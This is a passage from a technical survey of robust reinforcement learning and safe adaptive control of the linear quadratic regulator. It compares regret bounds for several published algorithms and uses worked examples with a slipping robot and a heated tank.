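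When part of the ambiguity must stay, designers nest one set inside another. The inner, statistical set surrounds the model estimated from training data, and its radius shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$ with the number $N$ of observations. The outer set adds a robustness margin of fixed radius $\rho$ around every model in the inner one. Suppose a robot has a slip rate of 0.20 per step in the test hall, and the designer wants protection against a rate up to 0.10 higher at the customer's site. After 100 steps, the 95 per cent interval for the test hall is about ±0.08, so the robot has to allow for a slip rate of 0.38 at the customer's site. After 10,000 steps, it has to allow for 0.31. Even unlimited data would only lower this to 0.30.

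### Robust regret

Let $P^*$ be the training environment and $B_\rho(P^*)$ the set of environments that lie within $\rho$ of it at every state and action. Write $V_\rho^\pi$ for the robust value of a policy $\pi$ over this set. If the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its robust regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret}_\rho(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \max_\pi V_\rho^\pi - V_\rho^{\pi_k} \Big).$$

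Robust regret reduces to ordinary regret when $\rho = 0$. When $\rho > 0$, the agent still collects all its data in $P^*$, so it never experiences the losses that robust regret measures.

Suppose the robot can deliver parcels over a ramp, which earns a reward of 1 unless it slips, or through a carpeted corridor, which always earns 0.72. The ramp averages 0.8 in the test hall but might average only 0.7 at the customer's site, so the corridor is the better robust choice. Over 1,000 trips, always taking the corridor gives an ordinary regret of 80 and no robust regret, while always taking the ramp gives a robust regret of 20 and no ordinary regret. If the customer's floor is just like the test hall's, a robot that takes the corridor loses 0.08 per trip through excess caution, and no amount of training data will remove that loss.

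### Optimism about the estimate, pessimism about the perturbation

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, claimed the first regret bound for this setting. One of their motivating cases is a company that trains a policy on its own system for clients who keep the details of theirs private. Their algorithm, ROPO, estimates the value of each action as

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \min\Big\{ \hat r(s,a) + \min_{P \in B_\rho(\hat P_{s,a})} \sum_{s'} P(s')\hat V(s') + b(s,a),\ H \Big\},$$

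where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The inner minimum is pessimistic about the perturbation, and its radius never changes. The bonus $b$ supplies the optimism and shrinks with data, like the bonuses in the previous section, where the pessimism faded as well.

In the ramp example, suppose the bonus is $0.5/\sqrt N$ after $N$ crossings and the measured slip rate is 0.2. After 25 crossings the ramp's score is $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$, so the robot keeps using it. After 625 crossings the bonus has fallen to 0.02 and the score equals the corridor's 0.72. The robot soon switches to the corridor permanently, with a robust regret of about 12.5.

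ROPO changes its policy more gradually. After each episode it multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\beta \hat Q}$, where $\beta$ is a learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Its policy therefore stays randomised, which can be necessary when the perturbations of different actions are linked. When the perturbations are separate, Dong and colleagues state a regret of order $H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, up to logarithmic factors. In a small grid world, their agent earned more reward than a non-robust one when they perturbed the agents' movements after training.

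However, in the later paper *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that the proof misuses a lemma and that the bound is invalid. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found essential flaws in the proof.

### A state that training never reaches

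Lu, Zhong and colleagues use a very small example to show that no algorithm can achieve such a bound in general. They measure $\rho$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The worst environment within this distance moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst state, even if training never reaches that state.

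The example has a good state and a bad state. Each episode starts in the good state, lasts three steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in that state. In training the agent never leaves the good state, whatever it does. If it were in the bad state at the second step, one of its two actions would return it to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$. The agent doesn't know which action has the higher probability.

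Take $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$. In the worst environment, the agent falls into the bad state with probability 0.1 at the first transition. From there, the right action returns it with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. From the good state at the second step, the agent can still expect $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. The robust value of the whole episode is therefore

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 2.79$$

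with the right action and 2.73 with the wrong one. The wrong action costs 0.06 per episode, which is $\rho(p-q)$.

The training data are the same whichever action is right. If the agent plans to use the first action with probability $x$, it loses $0.06(1-x)$ per episode on average when that action is right and $0.06x$ when it is wrong. These losses add up to 0.06 in each episode, so at least one averages 0.03 or more over the episodes. Every algorithm therefore has an expected robust regret of at least 300 after 10,000 episodes, and 30,000 after a million, in at least one of the two cases. Its ordinary regret is zero throughout, since every policy earns 3 in training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues use a similar construction for longer episodes to obtain a lower bound of order $\rho H K$.

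A simulator that can start in any state removes the difficulty, because trying one action ten times from the bad state would show with about 99 per cent probability whether it is the right one. A tiny probability of reaching the bad state in training does not help much. Lu, Zhong and colleagues consider a probability of $2^{-H}$, which for $H = 20$ is about one in a million. Dong and colleagues assume that every transition has some positive probability in training, but their bound doesn't depend on how small that probability is. The example therefore contradicts the bound itself, so a better proof would not fix it.

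### When the worst state leaves nothing to decide

Learning becomes possible again if some state has a robust value of zero even under the best policy. Lu, Zhong and colleagues call this condition vanishing minimal value. The simplest case is a fail-state, in which, for example, a broken robot earns no reward and cannot recover.

Suppose the example also has a fail-state. The worst environment now sends the agent there instead of to the bad state, because the bad state still offers some hope of return. The robust value is $1 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 2.71$ whatever the agent would do in the bad state, so it no longer needs to know which action is right. In general, if the lowest value of $V$ is zero,

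$$\min_{P \in B_\rho(P^*)} \mathbb{E}_P[V] = (1-\rho) \min_{P \le P^*/(1-\rho)} \mathbb{E}_P[V].$$

The minimum on the right covers only distributions that give each next state at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its training probability, so it excludes states that never occur in training. The factor $1-\rho$ accounts for the probability that the worst environment assigns to the worthless state.

Under this condition, their algorithm OPROVI-TV has a robust regret of order

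$$\sqrt{\min\{H, 1/\rho\}\, H^2 S A K},$$

up to logarithmic and lower-order terms. Wider protection makes learning easier here. With 100 steps per episode and $\rho = 0.1$, the agent needs about a tenth as many episodes as with $\rho = 0$ to reach the same accuracy. In the worst environment it can lose everything with probability 0.1 at each step, so rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead hardly matter.

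The condition suits tasks that end when a serious failure occurs. Lu, Zhong and colleagues apply it to a shop that learns from simulated demand how much stock to order, and they treat an excessive backlog as a permanent emergency. But a designer can't add a fail-state to just any problem. In the example above, adding one lowered the robust value from 2.79 to 2.71 because it protected the agent against breaking down instead of against landing in the bad state.

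### How often training visits the states that matter

He, Liu and colleagues instead measure how well training covers the worst case. For every policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state in the worst environment by the probability of being there in training. The largest of these numbers is the supremal visitation ratio, $C$. In the two-state example, $C$ is infinite. If the probability of being in the bad state were 0.001 in training and 0.101 in the worst environment, $C$ would be 101.

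Their algorithm, ORBIT, also adds a shrinking bonus to a worst-case estimate. For total variation, its regret is of order $\sqrt{C H^4 S^3 A K}$, plus a term that depends on $K$ only through logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{CK}$, so the dependence on $C$ and $K$ is the best possible. Raising $C$ from 1 to 101 makes the main term about ten times larger, so the agent needs about a hundred times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. They confirmed the direction of this effect in a small simulation, where raising $C$ with the number of episodes fixed made the learned policy worse.

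ORBIT also works with two other measures of distance, the $\chi^2$ and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. In another version, the designer sets a penalty for perturbing the environment instead of a fixed radius, and the regret still grows like $\sqrt{CK}$. The weakness of all these results is that $C$ depends on the training environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) argue in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that $\chi^2$ and KL sets need no such condition, because any environment within a finite $\chi^2$ or KL divergence of training can reach only next states that training can also reach. For $\chi^2$ sets, they state that their algorithm, RVI-f (also called ORVIT), has regret of order $\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)SAK}$, which does not include the ratio $C$. In simulations of a gambling game and a slippery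 frozen lake, it had lower robust regret than ORBIT and a non-robust algorithm. But He, Liu and colleagues had already constructed problems with the same kinds of sets where $C$ grows exponentially and regret grows with it.

A short calculation supports He, Liu and colleagues. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions. At each one, a fair coin in training decides whether it continues to the next junction or enters a safe room that pays 1 for every remaining step. After the last junction it must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. In training it reaches the doors about once in a million episodes. A $\chi^2$ set of radius 1 includes the environment in which every coin sends the robot onwards, because the divergence between a fair coin and a certain outcome is

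$$\tfrac12(2-1)^2 + \tfrac12(0-1)^2 = 1.$$

In the worst case the robot therefore always faces the doors, and its robust value depends entirely on its choice there. Until it has seen the doors in training it can only guess, which loses half a unit per episode on average. Each additional junction doubles the expected wait before it sees them, while the stated $\chi^2$ bound grows only polynomially in the episode length and the number of states. So the bound can't hold in general without a condition like the one on $C$.

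The bound for KL sets avoids this contradiction because it contains the factor $e^{H^2}$. For $H = 20$ that factor exceeds $10^{173}$, so the bound has no practical use for episodes of this length.

### Problems with too many states to count

All these bounds grow with the number of states. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace the table of states with a class of candidate value functions, such as neural networks. Their algorithm, RFL, removes candidates that fit the robust Bellman equation much worse than the best candidate does on the data so far. It then follows the remaining candidate that predicts the highest return. The candidates form an uncertainty set that shrinks, while the radius $\rho$ inside the Bellman equation stays fixed.

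The table compares the stated bounds without logarithmic and lower-order terms. For RFL, $d$ measures how long new data can keep revealing errors in the candidates, and $B$ is the largest size of a term in the worst-case calculation. For KL sets, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in training.

| Algorithm | Distance | Main assumption | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV | Total variation | Some state has a robust value of zero | $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\rho\}H^2SAK}$ |
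| ORBIT | Total variation | Visitation ratio $C$ is finite and moderate | $\sqrt{CH^4S^3AK}$ |
| RVI-f | $\chi^2$ | None stated, but the junction example contradicts it | $\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)SAK}$ |
| RVI-f | KL | $p_{\min} > 0$ | $e^{H^2}\sqrt{H^4SAK/(p_{\min}\rho^2)}$ |
| RFL | All three | Suitable function classes; no next states that training cannot reach | $\sqrt{dH^2B^2K}$ |

RFL's function class must be rich enough that applying the robust Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. A second function class must represent the worst-case calculation, and any error in that representation adds to the regret. The junction example meets the condition on next states, and for a finite number of states the $\chi^2$ version of the bound is again polynomial in $H$, so the example counts against this result as well.

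*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends the approach to several agents. It obtains regret that grows more slowly than $K$ for one class of two-player games by assuming, much as He, Liu and colleagues do, that training covers the worst case well enough. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives optimal rates for learning with a simulator when agents maximise their long-run average reward, and leaves learning without one to future work.

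### Learning which states need protection

The algorithms above never reduce $\rho$. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied a case in which the agent can learn from data where protection is unnecessary. Some state-action pairs follow fixed probabilities, while others may respond arbitrarily, as if an adversary controlled them. The agent doesn't know in advance which are which. Their algorithm adapts to adversarial behaviour and achieves regret similar to that in an environment where all probabilities are fixed. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) describes a version that tries to tell the two kinds of pair apart, so that the agent can plan for the worst case only where it needs to.

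For example, suppose the robot slips 20, 22 and 19 times in three successive blocks of 100 steps in one aisle. In another aisle, it slips 20 times in the first 100 steps and 45 times in the next 100. The jump in the second aisle is almost four standard errors, so a fixed slip rate explains it poorly. The robot has reason to stay cautious in the second aisle and to rely on its estimate in the first. Lim and colleagues write in the journal version of their paper that choosing a suitable uncertainty set is crucial and that the literature had largely neglected this choice.

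This works only if the adversarial behaviour occurs while the agent is learning. An aisle can be regular in the test hall and still be more slippery at the customer's site. Data from the test hall can lower the slip rate that the robot plans for from 0.38 to 0.30, because the extra 0.08 came from uncertainty about the test hall. Of the remaining 0.30, 0.1 is the designer's judgement of how much the two floors may differ, and only evidence about the customer's floor, or floors like it, could justify reducing it.

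## How fast excess caution is recovered

A robot that learns on the same floor where it will work needs no safety margin for differences between sites. If the floor never changes, data can eventually remove all of the robot's excess caution. Theorists best understand how quickly this happens for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Most robust adaptive model predictive control (MPC) schemes guarantee safety but have no comparable guarantee of how quickly excess caution shrinks.

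### The linear quadratic regulator

The system follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, and each step costs

$$\ell(x_t,u_t) = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t .$$

The matrix $Q$ sets the price of being away from the target, which is zero, and $R$ sets the price of control effort. The agent knows both prices but not $A$ and $B$. If it did know them, and there were no limits on the state or input, the best policy would be a linear feedback $u = -Kx$. Its regret after $T$ steps is

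$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_t,u_t) - T J^*, \qquad J^* = \min_K \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac1n\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(x_t,u_t) .$$

When there are limits, the minimum covers only the linear feedbacks that respect them. The best policy is usually not linear in this case, so an agent with no regret against this minimum may still perform worse than the best policy. But as Li, Das and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, nobody can compute the best policy efficiently, even for a known system.

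Suppose the agent should keep the tank with $a = 0.5$ near zero, and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. The best feedback is $u = -0.266x$, and its average cost is 1.133 times the disturbance variance. If the agent believes that $a = 0.6$ and uses the best feedback for that value, this factor rises by 0.008. If it believes that $a = 0.7$, the factor rises by 0.035. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the increase in cost, because the cost curve is flat around its minimum. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that in general the increase is at most proportional to the squared model error, once the estimate is close enough.

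This changes when the task has a limit. In the earlier task of heating the tank as far as its limit allowed, excess caution doubled whenever the error in the upper end of the set doubled. More heating would still help at the limit, so the best input is right at the edge of what is allowed, and the agent loses performance in proportion to the distance it keeps from that edge.

### Where the two rates come from

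Suppose the agent spends its first $n$ steps on probing, at a cost of one unit each, and then stops. If its set now has radius $1/\sqrt n$ and every later step loses an amount equal to the radius, the regret is about

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n} .$$

With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the total is 32,600 for 1,000 probes, 20,000 for 10,000 probes and 103,000 for 100,000 probes. The two terms are equal at $n = T^{2/3}$, and the smallest possible total is also of order $T^{2/3}$.

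If the loss is proportional to the squared radius, the sum becomes $n + T/n$, and its terms are equal at $n = \sqrt T$, or 1,000 steps. The sum is the same if the loss is proportional to the radius but the radius falls like $1/n$, as it can in set-membership estimation with bounded disturbances.

The agent may also learn from ordinary operation, without separate probes. If the radius at step $t$ is still $1/\sqrt t$, losses proportional to the radius total about $2\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, and losses proportional to its square total only about $\ln T$.

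| Loss per step | Radius of the set | Order of regret | For a million steps, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to radius | $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ paid probes | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Proportional to squared radius | $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ paid probes | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Proportional to radius | $1/n$ after $n$ paid probes | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| Proportional to radius | $1/\sqrt t$ from ordinary operation | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
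| Proportional to squared radius | $1/\sqrt t$ from ordinary operation | $\log T$ | 14 |

These sums are heuristics, but the proved bounds are close to them. An agent with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ needs a run 1,000 times as long to cut its average loss per step to a tenth, while an agent with regret of order $\sqrt T$ needs a run 100 times as long.

### Learning without limits

In *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) proved the first regret bound for this problem, of order $\sqrt T$. Their agent is given a bounded set that contains the true model, and the state is unconstrained. The agent is optimistic. It picks the model in its least-squares confidence set with the lowest achievable cost, then applies the best feedback for that model. However, the bound grows exponentially with the dimension, and picking the model is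 a non-convex problem with no efficient solution known at the time.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) replaced optimism with robustness. The agent starts with a feedback controller that stabilises the true system, which has Gaussian disturbances. It works in episodes, each twice as long as the last. In each one, it runs its current controller with random noise added to the inputs, then estimates the model by least squares and computes a new controller that is stable for all models within the estimated error. This was the first algorithm with both a manageable computing time and a proof that regret grows more slowly than $T$, and it required no assumptions that a designer could not check.

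Its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the proof uses a version of the argument in the first row of the table. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $T\sigma^2$ to the regret over an episode of $T$ steps. The estimation error is about $1/(\sigma\sqrt T)$, and robust planning loses performance per step in proportion to it. The best compromise is $\sigma^2 = T^{-1/3}$. For a million steps, the variance and the error are then both 0.01, and each adds about 10,000 units to the regret.

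Dean and colleagues also proved that information has a price. Let $f(T)$ be the amount of excitation that the data contain even in the least explored direction. More precisely, it is a lower bound, valid with probability $1-\delta$, on the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_t z_t z_t^\top$, where $z_t$ lists the state and input. For long enough runs, every algorithm then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \ \ge\ \tfrac12(1-\delta)\,\lambda_{\min}(R)\,\big(1+\sigma_{\min}(K^*)^2\big)\, f(T-T_0) - C_0 ,$$

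where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the smallest eigenvalue and singular value, $K^*$ is the best feedback, and $T_0$ and $C_0$ do not depend on $T$. For the tank, each unit of excitation costs at least about half a unit of regret. The cost arises because data from a fixed feedback cannot separate $a$ from $b$, as described earlier, so the agent has to depart from the best one.

The paper's algorithm creates excitation of order $T^{2/3}$, so its regret does grow that fast. The bound also suggests that an algorithm with regret of order $T^\alpha$ has a model error of at least about $T^{-\alpha/2}$. After a million steps, this is 0.01 for $T^{2/3}$ and 0.03 for $\sqrt T$, so the agent with less regret has a less accurate model of its system.

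Simchowitz and Foster determined how fast regret must grow in the problem without limits. Their agent starts with a stabilising feedback, later acts as if its best estimate were exact, and adds a little noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Since the loss is proportional to the squared estimation error, the trade-off is now $T\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt T$. For $d_x$ state variables and $d_u$ inputs, the regret is of order $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

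The proof of that limit uses systems that behave identically under the best feedback for one of them. With $u = -0.266x$, a tank with $(a,b) = (0.5, 1)$ behaves exactly like one with $(0.633, 1.5)$, but the best feedback for the second tank is $u = -0.303x$. An agent has to deviate from its feedback to tell them apart, and learning faster requires deviations that add more regret. If the agent knew $b$, it could learn $a$ from ordinary data without deviating, as in the last row of the table. *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) proves that regret then grows only logarithmically. The same holds if only $B$ is unknown, under a mild extra condition.

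### Limits at every step

Li and colleagues required every state and input to stay within linear limits for all disturbances up to a known bound. Their agent starts near the target. Its initial set of models contains the true one and is small enough for a single feedback law to stabilise every model in it. At least one linear policy must also meet the limits with a margin. The disturbances are random and vary in every direction.

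The agent picks the best policy for its estimated model but tightens the limits in proportion to the radius of its uncertainty set, so the loss is also proportional to the radius. In each episode, it adds noise of a fixed size for about the first $T^{2/3}$ steps and none after that. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, as the heuristic predicts. The inputs always stay within their limits, and the states stay within theirs with a chosen high probability.

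Switching between two policies can break a limit even if each is safe on its own, because the state at the switch still reflects inputs that the old policy chose. The agent therefore changes its policy in small steps. Its least-squares uncertainty sets are not nested, so a straight path from the old policy to the new one might leave both safe ranges. To avoid this, the agent goes through an intermediate policy that is safe for both sets. Intersecting all past sets would make them nested, but every update would then add constraints to the planning problem.

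Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, reached $\sqrt T$ for systems with one state variable and one input. They limit the expected next state, $ax_t + bu_t$. For bounded disturbances this is equivalent to limiting the state itself, but a limit on the expected state also makes sense for Gaussian disturbances. Their agent knows a range for $a$ and $b$ and starts with a controller that keeps some distance from the limits.

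They also chose a more demanding benchmark, the best truncated linear controller, which applies linear feedback and corrects the input only when the expected next state would cross a limit. Suppose a tank's level may rise 1 unit above its target but fall only 0.2 below it. Plain linear feedback has to respond equally strongly in both directions, so the tighter lower limit makes it respond too strongly above the target. The truncated controller can respond weakly above the target and still keep the level from falling past the lower limit.

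After about $\sqrt T$ steps of exploration, the agent compares the size of the disturbances with the limits:

- **The disturbances are small.** It uses the best feedback for a system without limits and corrects it when necessary. Corrections occur on a share of at most about $T^{-1/4}$ of the steps and cost about $T^{-1/4}$ each. Over a million steps, that is 3 per cent of the steps at 0.03 units each, or 1,000 units.
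- **The disturbances are large.** The limits now force corrections on a constant share of the steps. A corrected input is no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the data separate $a$ from $b$ without any probing. The error falls like $1/\sqrt t$, and the losses add up to order $\sqrt T$.

Enforcing safety limits reduces performance, but it can also produce data that make the agent less cautious. A companion paper by Schiffer and Janson (2024), subtitled *Generalized Baselines*, calls this effect "free exploration". The argument depends on there being only one dimension, and it is unclear whether it extends to more.

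### Mixing an optimistic policy with a safe one

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved $\sqrt T$ regret for any number of dimensions by replacing hard limits with chance constraints, which require each limit $\alpha^\top z_t \le \beta$ to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. Hard limits can't be guaranteed in their setting because the disturbances are Gaussian, with a known covariance. A chance constraint is much weaker than a hard limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, it permits an average of 50,000 violations in a million steps. Regret is measured against the best stable linear feedback under the same constraints.

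The agent describes a policy by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the states and inputs that it produces in the long run. Both the cost and the limits are linear in $\Sigma$, since for a Gaussian $z_t$ with mean zero the chance constraint is equivalent to

$$\alpha^\top \Sigma\, \alpha \le \frac{\beta^2}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)^2} .$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ it is 1.645, so in a tank with a limit of 1, the standard deviation of the temperature may be at most 0.61.

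The agent must know a safe policy that meets the constraints with some margin, and an upper bound on the size of $A$ and $B$. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. For a start-up phase of order $\sqrt T$ steps, it adds random inputs to the safe policy and makes a first estimate of the model.
2. It computes an optimistic $\Sigma^o$, which has the lowest cost of all covariances that satisfy the limits and that the true system might be able to produce, given the estimation error.
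3. It estimates the covariance $\Sigma^{\text{safe}}$ of the safe policy.
4. It forms the mixture $\varphi\,\Sigma^o + (1-\varphi)\,\Sigma^{\text{safe}}$ with the largest $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 that passes a pessimistic test. The test adds the penalty $\mu\,\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}\Sigma)$ to the left side of the constraint, where $V$ collects the excitation in the data and $\mu$ is of order $\sqrt T$.
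5. It moves its actual policy gradually towards the mixture, and returns to step 2 when the determinant of $V$ has doubled.

Hutchinson and colleagues call steps 2 to 4 scaled-back optimism, a technique from earlier work on bandits. The weight $\varphi$ has a simple lower bound. Suppose the safe policy passes the pessimistic test with a margin of $s$. The optimistic policy satisfies the limits without the penalty, so it can fail the test by at most its own penalty $U$. The mixture then exceeds the threshold by at most $\varphi U - (1-\varphi)s$, which is zero at

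$$\varphi = \frac{s}{s+U} .$$

This is the same formula that limited how often the delivery robot could try its shortcut. The predicted cost is also linear in $\Sigma$, so $1-\varphi$ is the share of the predicted improvement that the agent still gives up. The table shows this for a margin of 0.1, a safe policy with a cost of 3 per step, and an optimistic policy with a predicted cost of 1.

| Uncertainty penalty $U$ | Weight on the optimistic policy | Share of improvement given up | Predicted cost per step |
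|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 75% | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 9% | 1.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1% | 1.02 |

The agent needs no further probing after the start-up phase, because the penalty counts only uncertainty in the directions that the chosen policy uses. A policy that moves the system strongly in some direction also produces data about that direction, which shrinks the penalty. Over the whole run, the shares given up sum to at most order $\sqrt T/s$. The other sources of regret, including the start-up phase and the gradual changes of policy, are also of order $\sqrt T$.

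The gradual changes keep the real covariance close to the intended one at every step, which a bound on total cost alone would not require. For the same reason, the agent uses its data only after a delay that grows like $\log T$. Its current policy then does not depend on the latest disturbances, and the state stays Gaussian given the older data.

| Work | Limits | Disturbances | What the agent must know | Regret |
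|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári | None | Random | A bounded set containing the model | $\sqrt T$ |
| Dean and colleagues | None | Gaussian | A stabilising feedback | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Simchowitz and Foster | None | Gaussian | A stabilising feedback | $\sqrt T$ |
| Li and colleagues | Hard, on states and inputs | Bounded | A small set containing the model, with a strictly safe policy | $T^{2/3}$ |
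| Schiffer and Janson | On the expected next state, one dimension | Sub-Gaussian (no heavy tails) | Ranges for $a$ and $b$, and a safe controller | $\sqrt T$ |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Chance constraints on states and inputs | Gaussian | A strictly safe policy and a bound on the model | $\sqrt T$ |

For hard limits in several dimensions, the best rate in the table is still $T^{2/3}$. Even with limits, no algorithm can beat $\sqrt T$ in general, because the limits may be so loose that the problem is the same as without them.

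### What the order of growth hides

A bound of order $\sqrt T$ is eventually smaller than one of order $T^{2/3}$, but if its constant is $C$ times as large, it becomes smaller only after $C^6$ steps. That is a million steps for $C = 10$ and a trillion for $C = 100$.

The constants in the proofs are often much larger than the values seen in practice. Simchowitz and Foster bound the loss from a wrong model by $142\,\|P\|^8$ times the squared error, where $P$ measures the long-run cost of the best controller. For the tank, $P = 1.133$, so the bound's factor is 385, while the true factor is about 0.8.

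The start-up phase of Hutchinson and colleagues is an extreme case. Even with every quantity in their formula at its most favourable value, the phase lasts more than $10^9\sqrt T$ steps, so it would outlast a run of $T$ steps unless $T$ exceeded $10^{18}$. The theorem shows how regret grows as $T$ becomes large, but nobody could use these settings on a real machine.

The bound grows faster with dimension when the variables have limits. For four state variables and two inputs, the factor $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x}$ in the bound without limits is 4. With an upper and lower limit on each variable, the corresponding factor in the bound of Li and colleagues is about 690. Doubling the number of state variables and inputs multiplies the first factor by 2.8 and the second by 27.

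A smaller safety margin can lengthen the start-up phase and increase the bound on the regret from mixing. In the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, the size of the start-up noise is proportional to the known policy's margin. Halving that margin halves the noise, and the phase may have to last four times as long to give the same accuracy. The margin $s$ in the pessimistic test is roughly proportional to the square of the policy's margin, so it falls to about a quarter, and the bound on the regret from mixing becomes about four times as large. The algorithm of Li and colleagues cannot start without a margin. Its regret bound assumes that the initial uncertainty tightens the limits by no more than a quarter of that margin. If the initial uncertainty set is too wide to meet this condition, the agent has to explore with a known safe policy first, and the bound does not account for that time.

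Dean and colleagues simulated their robust algorithm 500 times on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, alongside an approximate version of the optimistic method and a method that drew its model at random from the uncertainty set. All had similar regret, although in theory regret grows more slowly with optimism. The robust method's intermediate controllers had consistently lower long-run costs, so it would have been the best choice if learning had stopped early. For every method, Dean and colleagues set the size of the uncertainty set from the true estimation error, which a real agent does not know, but they found that this had little effect on regret.

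## When wrong assumptions shrink the set past the truth

The guarantees so far hold only while the uncertainty set contains the true model. In the tank example, the disturbance can reach 0.1 in either direction, but suppose the designer sets the bound at 0.07. The agent makes the same two observations at $x = 1$ as before, 0.55 and 0.42, and keeps every value of $a$ within 0.07 of both. This leaves [0.48, 0.49], which excludes the true value of 0.5. The agent then allows itself an input of $1 - 0.49 - 0.07 = 0.44$, and the tank can reach 1.04.

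| Assumed disturbance bound | Set for $a$ after two observations | Largest input the agent allows itself | Highest next state that can really occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | [0.40, 0.57] | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 (true) | [0.45, 0.52] | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 0.07 | [0.48, 0.49] | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| 0.06 | empty | none | – |

The narrowest set in the table is the only one that excludes the true value of $a$. A bound that is too low makes the agent rule out more models, so a small set isn't evidence that the set is correct. With a bound of 0.06, no value of $a$ fits both observations, so the agent at least learns that one of its assumptions is false.

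With a bound of 0.07, the set will probably become empty only after the tank has overheated, which is too late for a warning. The agent's input is safe for every model in the set and every disturbance within the assumed bound, so if the tank still exceeds its limit, no model in the set can explain the observation and the set becomes empty. If the disturbance is uniform, the next step from $x = 1$ has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, but only a 5 per cent chance of emptying the set without exceeding it.

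### A bound taken from the largest residual

A designer who doesn't know the disturbance bound may estimate it from the largest residual, which is the largest difference between an observed state and the best-fitting model's prediction. This estimate never exceeds the true bound and is usually below it. According to Li and colleagues, it falls short because the largest disturbance may not have occurred yet and because the fitted model absorbs part of the disturbances that have.

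If the tank's disturbance is uniform and the agent keeps observing from $x = 1$, the estimate averages 0.082 after 10 observations and 0.098 after 100. It is much less reliable when large disturbances are rare. If the disturbance comes near its bound only once in 1,000 steps, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 observations will include no disturbance that large. Yet an agent that uses the estimate as its bound at $x = 1$ is always left with only one value of $a$, however many observations it has made.

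Adding a margin to the estimate, as UCB-SME does, can restore coverage. A designer can also set a minimum width for the set. If the set for $a$ must extend at least 0.05 either side of its centre, [0.48, 0.49] becomes [0.435, 0.535], which contains the true value. The agent allows itself an input of 0.395, which is safe even though its disturbance bound is still wrong. But an agent with the correct bound would also have to keep this width and would give up 0.05 units of input at $x = 1$ however much it learned. A minimum width also protects only against errors smaller than the designer allowed for.

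### A model class without the truth

Coverage can also fail when the disturbance bound is right but the equation is wrong. Suppose the tank keeps a larger share of its warmth when it is hotter, so that it really follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.3\,x_t + 0.2\,x_t^2 + u_t + w_t .$$

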